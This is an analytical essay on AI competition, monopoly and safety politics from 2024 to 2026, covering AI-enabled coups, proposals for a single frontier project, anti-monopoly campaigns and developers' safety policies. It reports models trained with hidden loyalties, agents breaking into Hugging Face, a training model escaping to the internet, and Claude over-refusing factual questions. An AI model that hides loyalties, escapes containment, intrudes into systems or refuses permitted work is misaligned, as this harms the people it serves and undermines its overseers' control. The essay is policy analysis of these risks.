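Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decrees and technicians to keep the power on. If enough of these people refuse, the coup fails, and the fear of refusal probably deters many people from trying. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that very capable AI could remove this obstacle by letting a leader replace people who might refuse with systems that would not.

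This could happen openly. A head of government might order the armed forces and the civil service to use AI systems that obey only him, and then dismiss the people those systems had replaced. It could also happen in secret, if a few insiders trained a model to appear law-abiding while it served them. This loyalty might spread to later models if the first one helped to train them. Or a small group might keep for itself the only systems that excel at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and so gain the abilities of a large organisation without having to persuade many people.

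A single project makes all of this easier, for reasons that Forethought's earlier analysis also gave. If three developers have similar systems, an official who misuses one of them still faces two developers with comparable systems. Engineers at the rival developers may also be able to detect a hidden loyalty. Commercial pressure makes each company sell its best systems soon after building them, whereas a monopoly can keep its best system to itself for years.

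Having several developers does not rule out a coup. Each has a small group of insiders who might attempt one, and a company that gets far enough ahead has the same exclusive access as a monopoly. The argument also depends on AI that can replace soldiers as well as office workers, so it applies more to the AGI these projects hope to build than to a chatbot. But if they succeeded, most of the exclusive projects would be the only ones in the world with such a system.

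The Intelsat plan's draft treaty would require rules against an AI that is loyal to any single country or person, and the shutdown switches would let other governments act if those rules failed. Forethought also expects a coalition to be safer than one democracy, because every member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. A single country could elect a leader with authoritarian ambitions, but it is much less likely that most of the coalition's leaders would share those ambitions at the same time.

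Forethought's two analyses are mostly compatible, though they appear to contradict each other. An international coalition may well be safer than a purely American project but more dangerous than several well-regulated companies. The 2026 proposal tentatively favors the coalition over all feasible alternatives, but one of its main doubts is that a coalition could concentrate power more than regulated private development would.

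### Fewer attempts, slower progress and shared pre-training

The best argument for a single project is that it could lead to fewer dangerous models being built. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, one developer is also less likely than three to release a dangerous model by mistake. But a single project can build many models. If it built ten dangerous ones, with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging each one safe, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40 per cent. A monopoly is safer in this respect only if it uses its freedom from rivals to build fewer dangerous models or to check each model more carefully.

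How fast a single project moves would depend on its instructions and on whether it still has a foreign rival to beat. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow progress, which critics often call a drawback but defenders can welcome because it gives safety research more time to catch up. MAGIC would wait for proof of safety before it built stronger models. The Intelsat project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the trade-off is worthwhile if the project can then stop and start as it needs to.

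Hadshar and Davidson suggested a compromise in which the project would do only pre-training and safety tests. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. The project would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell the results. Electricity is often sold this way, with one company owning the wires and many selling power over them.

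The compromise would keep competition on price and quality, and it would give engineers outside the project a chance to find a hidden loyalty in the model. But the project could still keep its best model for itself, since it has to share only models that come close to it. Pre-training is also no longer the only stage that matters for safety. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes a safety case before some large runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves through trial and error. It does so when it expects a run to make the model meaningfully more capable. If private companies could carry out such runs on the shared model, they would keep racing at that stage, but if only the project could, they would have less to compete over.

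Another version would keep several independent developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This is closer to the licences proposed in 2023 than to MAGIC. It would let a regulator slow the whole field without owning any of it, although the regulator would still need the courage to refuse a powerful applicant.

### Whether public ownership answers the objection

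Some anti-monopoly complaints don't apply to a public monopoly. It has no shareholders who profit from high prices, and it has no reason to favour its own products over those of companies that depend on it, unless it also competes with them. American reformers have long tolerated monopolies in water and electricity if the supplier serves everybody at a regulated price. Someone who mainly objects to private profit from a technology everybody needs could support a public frontier project without contradicting herself.

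The movement's political complaint is much harder to answer. An antitrust agency can sue a private company that abuses its power, and the agency's own power does not depend on that company. A government that owned the only frontier developer would have to police itself, and it might rely on the project's systems for defence and intelligence. Someone who objects to concentrated power as such would probably find a public monopoly worse than a private one, because it would give the most powerful AI to the country's most powerful institution. International control reduces this danger only if the other members can stop the largest one.

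Some of these projects would also be less public than they sound. Under the Intelsat plan, the members would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and could later vote to hand the intellectual property to a private company. A company that won the whole contract would have government money for enormous training runs that the law barred its competitors from matching. Anti-monopoly campaigners could reasonably call that a publicly funded private monopoly. Splitting the work among several contractors would help, but it would bring back some of the rivalry the project was supposed to remove.

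Altman offered a stricter test in his September statement, saying that no single lab or country should accumulate outsized power. Aschenbrenner's project fails this test outright. The Intelsat plan does better, but it still gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Forethought defends that share as necessary for American participation, because it thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance with no foreign votes.

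## Anti-monopoly language in safety campaigns, 2024 to 2026

While some safety advocates were designing a single frontier project, others were campaigning against the companies that would probably staff it. From 2024, these campaigns used much of the anti-monopoly movement's vocabulary, including "oligarchs", "billionaires" and "concentrated power". But they mostly asked for binding rules on the existing AI companies, and seldom for more companies at the frontier.

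### How Big Tech became the opponent

In early 2024, supporters of AI regulation were arguing with one another. Those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, accused safety advocates of distracting legislators with speculation. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a self-described member of the safety community, argued that both camps should be fighting the technology industry's lobbyists instead. It reported that Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI and cited a finding that industry and its trade associations had two thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023. It also said that OpenAI had publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

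The essay uses "Big Tech" loosely. Its targets include Mistral, a French start-up, as well as Meta and IBM, because it criticizes their lobbying rather than their size. It calls for mandatory evaluations, standards and more democratic oversight of AI development, but not for more rivals to Google or OpenAI. It is therefore poor evidence that safety advocates demand competition and then obstruct it.

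The next fight was over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz wanted spending bills to include a moratorium on state AI regulation, and Josh Hawley, a fellow Republican, opposed him. A bipartisan framework from June 2026 would have temporarily overridden many state laws (Cappelletti and Kim, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, 2026). By November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

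Campaigners can easily present opposition to pre-emption as resistance to Big Tech, since the state laws bind companies that federal law largely leaves unregulated. But complying with many different state laws is another cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, so someone who cares about small developers could favour a single federal rule. This argument is weak against California's SB 53, which exempts most small developers, but stronger against state laws without such an exemption.

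The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, had once worked closely with the companies. Its 2017 Asilomar conference produced 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed. In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to New Orleans to discuss new principles and invited nobody from the industry. The institute's Emilia Javorsky called this "a very deliberate design choice" in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). She had noticed that corporate interests eventually dominated the meetings they attended.

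The following month the institute launched an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accused the companies of "concentrating extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). He also complained that the companies had harmed children and would eliminate jobs. These complaints were about what the companies do and how much power they have, so having more companies like them would not necessarily satisfy him.

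After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, consumer advocates used similar language. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) complained that Big Tech was building powerful AI without binding standards for safety, security, transparency or accountability, and asked Congress to investigate. The same complaint would apply to a start-up that built the same systems without such standards.

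### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The New Orleans meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the institute published on 4 March. Its endorsers include trade unions, evangelical leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. Nguyen reports that 94 per cent of attendees approved even the least popular principle.

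One of the principles reads, "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship must be avoided." This could mean that every AI monopoly has these three effects, in which case a single joint project would violate the principle. It could also mean that only monopolies with these effects are objectionable, which would allow a public project that shared its technology. The declaration does not say how to avoid monopolies. It does not mention breaking up companies, blocking mergers or publishing weights, and it sets no minimum number of developers.

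Another principle calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The two principles are compatible while the prohibition lasts, because nobody would have a monopoly on superintelligence. They may even support each other. If the first developer to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others, as the 2013 race model assumes, stopping the race would also prevent that monopoly. Meanwhile, developers behind the leaders could catch up to the permitted level.

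But the declaration doesn't say who may build superintelligence if scientists eventually agree that it is safe, and the endorsers would have to settle this. Letting every company build it might restart the race, while letting only one organisation build it would create the kind of power that the monopoly principle opposes.

For AI below the level of superintelligence, the declaration calls for independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before development starts, with the authority to forbid them. For a start-up, such a review could be as serious an obstacle as the licence Altman proposed in 2023. Another principle says that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. This guards against lobbying, but a small firm might still be unable to afford to comply with a rule that no company influenced.

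Project Liberty Institute signed the declaration but recognized part of the difficulty, adding that the provisions on liability and "mechanisms for ensuring competitive AI ecosystems" would need more work.

The personal version of the charge comes close to fitting one endorser, Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI. He signed the declaration, and in 2023 he co-wrote the MAGIC proposal for a single international project. He might reply that the principle concerns commercial monopolies, or that he has since changed his mind. If he still wants MAGIC, though, he owes the other signatories an explanation of why its exclusive powers would be acceptable. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, also endorsed the declaration.

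### What the groups ask for

Five of the seven groups below endorsed the declaration as organisations. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation signed as individuals, which does not commit their employers. "Silent" means the declaration takes no position on the subject, although a group may well have taken one elsewhere. A dash means the organisation itself did not endorse the declaration.

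| Group | Monopoly or Big Tech | Open weights | Compute | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Against AI monopolies and the power of "a handful of billionaires" | Silent | Silent | No superintelligence for now; otherwise silent |
| ControlAI | Against AI monopolies | Silent | Silent, but its founder's MAGIC paper bans outside training above 10^24 operations | No superintelligence for now; the MAGIC paper wants one frontier project |
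| PauseAI | Against AI monopolies | Silent | Silent | No superintelligence for now; otherwise silent |
| Encode | Against AI monopolies | Silent | Silent, but it sponsored SB 53, with duties above 10^26 operations and a public cluster | No superintelligence for now; SB 53 sets no limit |
| Public Citizen | Against AI monopolies and against Big Tech building AI without binding standards | Silent | Silent | No superintelligence for now; otherwise silent |
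| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | – | – | – | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | – | – | – |

In these documents, all five endorsing groups criticise monopoly or corporate conduct, but none asks for more frontier developers. The closest they come is the reference to entrepreneurship. The documents therefore don't support the first half of the charge that the groups want more competitors while supporting rules that reduce the number. A better criticism is that the groups have endorsed a principle against monopoly without saying how they would uphold it.

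The Tech Oversight Project, which also endorsed the declaration, has gone further. Its 2023 letter about Biden's executive order already combined the two aims, and after the November 2026 elections it urged the victorious Democrats to question technology executives and pass laws on social media, AI and data centres. A group with this programme does have to explain how its safety rules would affect smaller competitors.

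### Bernie Sanders

In October 2025 an interviewer asked Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, whether the government should break up OpenAI, and he answered "I do", according to Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025). He immediately added that "it's a deeper issue than that" and talked about lost jobs, AI companions and superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it was competing with much larger companies. Tangermann, in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI*, pointed out that customers can choose Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, which would make it difficult to prove in court that OpenAI has monopoly power.

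The effect of a break-up on the race would depend on where the government split the company. Separating OpenAI's consumer products from its research laboratory would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. Splitting the laboratory in two would add a developer, which by the logic of the 2013 model would usually make a disaster more likely. Axios did not report a plan for either kind of split.

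Sanders's later proposals took a different approach. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a federal moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026) presents the moratorium as a way to slow AI down until Congress has written rules. A draft of the bill from the same office (2026) quotes two of the safety advocates' best-known appeals, the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and the later call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

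Critics could argue that this safety proposal would entrench the largest firms. The moratorium would stop companies from building new data centres, but they could presumably keep using the ones they already had. A newcomer would have to rent computing power from those companies or do without. The moratorium would therefore slow the whole industry, but it could also strengthen the position of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A bill could reduce this advantage by requiring data centre owners to share their capacity.

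In June Sanders proposed that a public fund should own half the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI. He wanted a stake that large so that the public would have a say in the companies' decisions. Altman asked to meet him and supported the general idea but not the 50 per cent, according to Cappelletti and Kim. However, public ownership could weaken the government's interest in competition, because the fund would earn more if OpenAI had fewer rivals. The fund would also lose money during a long pause in AI development.

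On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them of earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous and asking them to pause. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes it, the bill would:

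- ban superintelligence permanently, for every person and organisation
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models
- punish companies with a "corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to 20 years in prison
- commit the United States to seeking the same ban worldwide

Sanders said the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", but the announcement does not mention breaking up companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that he had not yet released the full text.

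His ban is stricter than the one in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which scientists and the public could eventually lift. It is also easier to reconcile with a dislike of monopoly, because it would not give superintelligence to a public project either. The pause is harder to reconcile with that dislike. It would end once the agency had its review process, and the announcement does not say whether small developers would face that process on the same terms as Google.

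### Josh Hawley

Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has attacked monopoly for longer and in more detail. At a hearing in February 2025, he said he was "extremely concerned" about monopoly power in AI (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Questions Trump DOJ Antitrust Nominee on Antitrust Enforcement*, 2025). That April he called on the government to enforce antitrust law "to the hilt". But *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom* (Hawley, 2025) is mainly about Google's advertising business and Meta's social networks. He hoped a court might make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which would increase competition between social networks but not change the number of frontier developers.

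In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty for violations as at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that is at least $365 million, which Google could pay but most start-ups could not. Most start-ups are exempt for now because their models fall below the compute threshold.

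The bill's text, as published by US Congress, defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system, so a developer above the threshold could not avoid the review by giving its model away. That makes sense if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but it would also delay releases that might help smaller companies compete.

The bill includes both of the aims in this dispute. According to Reason (2025), the department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It would also examine whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend measures, possibly including nationalisation. The same officials might therefore have to report a loss of competition as a harm and then consider whether the government should take over frontier AI. Hawley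 and Blumenthal did not commit themselves to nationalisation, but the list of incidents does not rank the dangers by priority.

Hawley's more recent proposals mostly concern corporate duties. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he accuses Big Tech of wanting "technocratic oligarchy". He asks for binding legal requirements on data centres, and for criminal penalties on companies whose products sexually solicit children or coach them toward self-harm. He also wants the government to study the labour market and help workers adapt. He does not call for breaking up any company. In September, as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His letter to Altman referred to experts' warnings about existential risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Big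 Tech*, his Senate office's page of press releases, also lists a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems.

Hawley's record is therefore less contradictory than selected quotations might suggest. He wants to break up social media and advertising companies, and to impose duties and liability on AI companies. Google and Meta belong to both groups, but a company can sell its advertising business and also submit its models for testing.

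Blumenthal's position is harder to defend. In February 2026 he joined Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden in asking regulators to investigate deals in which Meta, Google and Nvidia license a smaller AI developer's technology and hire its best people without formally buying it. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), published by Warren's Senate office, warns that such deals risk "driving up prices and choking off innovation". Blumenthal wants to preserve small developers and also to have the most powerful models reviewed before release. He can do both as long as the small developers stay below the threshold for review, but if one of them reached the frontier, his safety bill would add to the costs of a company he had wanted to protect.

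### What the alliance gains, and where it divides

Attacking Big Tech gives safety advocates allies with far larger memberships. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators alone, but that they would be more nervous if it acted with other unions, churches and people from the other party. Anti-monopoly language also helps advocates answer the accusation of regulatory capture that Altman faced in 2023, because a coalition that excludes the companies is harder to portray as working for them.

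More moderate campaigners can point to Sanders as the alternative if their own proposals fail. Brad Carson is a former congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that wants AI safeguards. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation, and that "plan B is Bernie at the moment" if it did not get that.

Antitrust had become a poor basis for cooperation between left and right. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) described how conservative legislators had mostly used antitrust to press complaints about censorship, and lost interest when the companies became friendlier to Trump. In April 2025 Bannon praised Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden. By November she was helping New York's mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, prepare for office, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether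 Mamdani was in the country legally. Four months later Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, agreeing that people should stay in control of AI even though their parties no longer agreed about antitrust.

The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, is not on the declaration's list of endorsing organisations. Its absence may have nothing to do with its views on competition, but many people in the anti-monopoly movement want a kind of competition that safety advocates have reason to fear. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has called for separating chipmakers from cloud companies and cloud companies from AI developers. In a passage that Tangermann quotes, he wrote that models should then "compete on merit". According to the race argument, closer competition between models makes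 developers neglect safety.

Separation might also change how a developer behaves. Google's advertising income lets Google DeepMind do research with no immediate commercial use. As an independent company, it would have to earn its own money or find new investors, and might release models sooner or accept riskier contracts. Losing Google's money and data could instead slow it down. An anti-monopoly campaigner may support the separation either way, but a safety advocate would first want to know which effect to expect. The two sides had a more immediate reason to disagree in September 2026, when Anthropic asked for permission to coordinate with its rivals.

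### What the polls asked

The poll that bears most directly on the conflict comes from one of the participants. The Future of Life Institute worked with Tavern Research to survey 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) gives these results, among others:

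| Position | Support | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly | 69% | 16% thought concentration natural and opposed punishing size |
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and controllable | 69% | 9% disagreed |
| Hold AI companies responsible for harms, with clear safety standards | 72% | 15% preferred light oversight aimed at negligence and fraud |
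| Keep humans in charge, prevent concentrated power and hold companies accountable | 80% | 10% preferred fast progress and few heavy rules |

The first two positions each had 69 per cent support, so if everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 38 per cent must have supported both. Many voters evidently see no conflict between opposing monopolies and prohibiting superintelligence, or have never had to think about one. These were the two least popular positions in the published summary.

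The wording probably helped the institute's side. The first position combines two ideas, so a voter who wanted AI's profits shared but had no objection to large companies would probably have chosen it. The alternative presents concentration as natural, which is a less attractive defense of large firms than their low prices or good products. The last position combines even more ideas. The margins are too wide for wording to explain them entirely, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

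Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That shows how much the subject mattered to voters, but someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer. Cappelletti and Kim mention a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70 per cent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, which is even weaker evidence of how many AI companies they want.

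The published summaries of these polls include no question that asks people to choose between the two aims, and none about open weights or a joint slowdown by rival companies. A pollster could test that choice by asking whether people would still support a safety rule if it reduced the number of companies building the most powerful AI from five to two, and then whether their answer would change if the two remaining companies had to submit to independent audits.

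## How developers behaved under competition, 2025 and 2026

The conduct of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether competition makes them less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies to account for less careful rivals, but in 2026 both also delayed models to their own disadvantage.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises to have strong safeguards in place before it releases any model that reaches the "High" threshold, such as one that could give an amateur real help in making a known biological weapon. In April 2025 the company announced an exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,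 we may adjust our requirements".

The full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done before lowering its own safeguards in that area. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer", a condition it added to avoid a race to the bottom.

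OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If a rival's model already explains to anyone how to make a pathogen, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to explain it too. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, whatever other developers have released. If two such models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent. Applied strictly, OpenAI's first condition should rule out weaker safeguards for such models.

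Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a promise to pause development. The policy had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

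An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The main promises concern models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic builds one and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to. It does not promise to delay if it has close rivals and one of them is careless.

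| Situation | OpenAI's policy, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, on conditions | No promise to delay |
| The company has a clear lead | Usual safeguards | Delays until it can show the risk is contained or loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Usual safeguards | Matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary |

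In the 2013 race model, too, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The leading AI models now perform almost equally well, so a clear lead is probably the least likely of the three situations.

Under both policies, one careless developer can affect what the others do. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will be careless, as with the unilateralist's curse. Advocates of fewer frontier developers can therefore cite the companies' own policies in support.

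Competition may not be the only reason for Anthropic's change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a motive not to notice or declare danger. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

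The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression.

These documents are good evidence that competition led the companies to promise less, because the companies give it as a reason. They are much poorer evidence that competition weakened the safeguards on any particular model. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". A company can also blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway, and Anthropic will often have to judge for itself which of these situations it is in.

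### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with a new model, o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Its new framework, published a few days later, recommended automated tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment".

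Shorter tests are the most direct sign of the behaviour that the race argument predicts, although they are not necessarily worse. GPT-4 was a much less familiar system in 2022 than o3 was in 2025, and a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But some dangers appear only after people have spent weeks trying to get round a model's safeguards, and faster computers do little to shorten that work.

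In October 2024, Anthropic began testing for dangerous capabilities every six months instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The change could therefore look careless to someone counting tests, even if it made the tests better. A better measure would be the number of serious faults found by the developer before release and by users afterwards, but developers do not report these numbers in a form that allows comparison.

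### Early leaders and late entrants

A related claim is that newcomers are more careless than the leaders because they have to catch up. If so, a rule that keeps newcomers out would improve safety even if it had no effect on the leaders.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade AI companies on their policies and conduct. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

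Older developers did not consistently score higher on safety, although the early leaders look safer at first sight. Anthropic, which had the highest score, was founded in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta opened its AI laboratory in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and still did badly. The founders' reasons for starting a company may matter more than when they started it, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety.

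The grades also depend heavily on what a company publishes. A developer that writes long reports about its tests gives the graders more to reward, and a Chinese company may have less reason to write them for an American institute. Money also affects the grades, because a company that already sells a popular model can pay for a large safety team. Late entrants often have little money, so the index can't show whether late entry or lack of money explains a D.

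The accidents of 2026 do not closely match the grades. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions into other organisations' computers by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic reported three after reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs. Google also had three, from May, but disclosed them only in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Google, an early leader, was slower to report its accidents than Anthropic, a younger company. The list is not a sound basis for ranking the four developers by safety, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more to report.

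### The slowdowns of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI accepted several delays. In August it announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. It also began to monitor its models more closely, at an estimated computing overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At that overhead, work that needed $100 of computing would cost $120, so a rival that skips the monitoring could do the same work for a sixth less.

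On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

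Anthropic's delay is more surprising, because no accident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

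Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. The article also says Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so at least one large rival kept up its pace.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so the products it was selling arrived on time. Its share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already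 told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would have legal consequences.

These delays disprove the crudest version of the race argument, in which no developer can slow down until everyone does. They are much weaker evidence against the 2013 model, which predicts only that competitors will take fewer precautions than they would without rivals. For example, OpenAI stopped for 11 days but might have stopped for three months if it had faced no competition.

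These events also show that a written policy is a poor guide to what a company will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In April, it added a sentence to its policy confirming that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed a model. That freedom evidently had some value, but a promise would have given rivals and the public more to rely on.

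Fear of more accidents, a lawsuit or new legislation could explain the delays just as well as a change in competition. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have found it easier to slow down because each could see the other doing so. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for such restraint between two firms, but Google's releases suggest that the restraint had not spread to the whole industry. That autumn, companies that wanted a more dependable arrangement called for a joint slowdown.

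### Rivals who look for each other's faults

Competitors have a motive to find weaknesses in one another's products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic acted on this motive by testing each other's public models. Each turned off some of its usual safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

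A single developer would have had nobody of comparable skill to test its models. However, the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release. Commercial rivalry also hindered cooperation. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, but kept access open for safety evaluations.

Developers also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and described his company's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains one way this happens. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.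 After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

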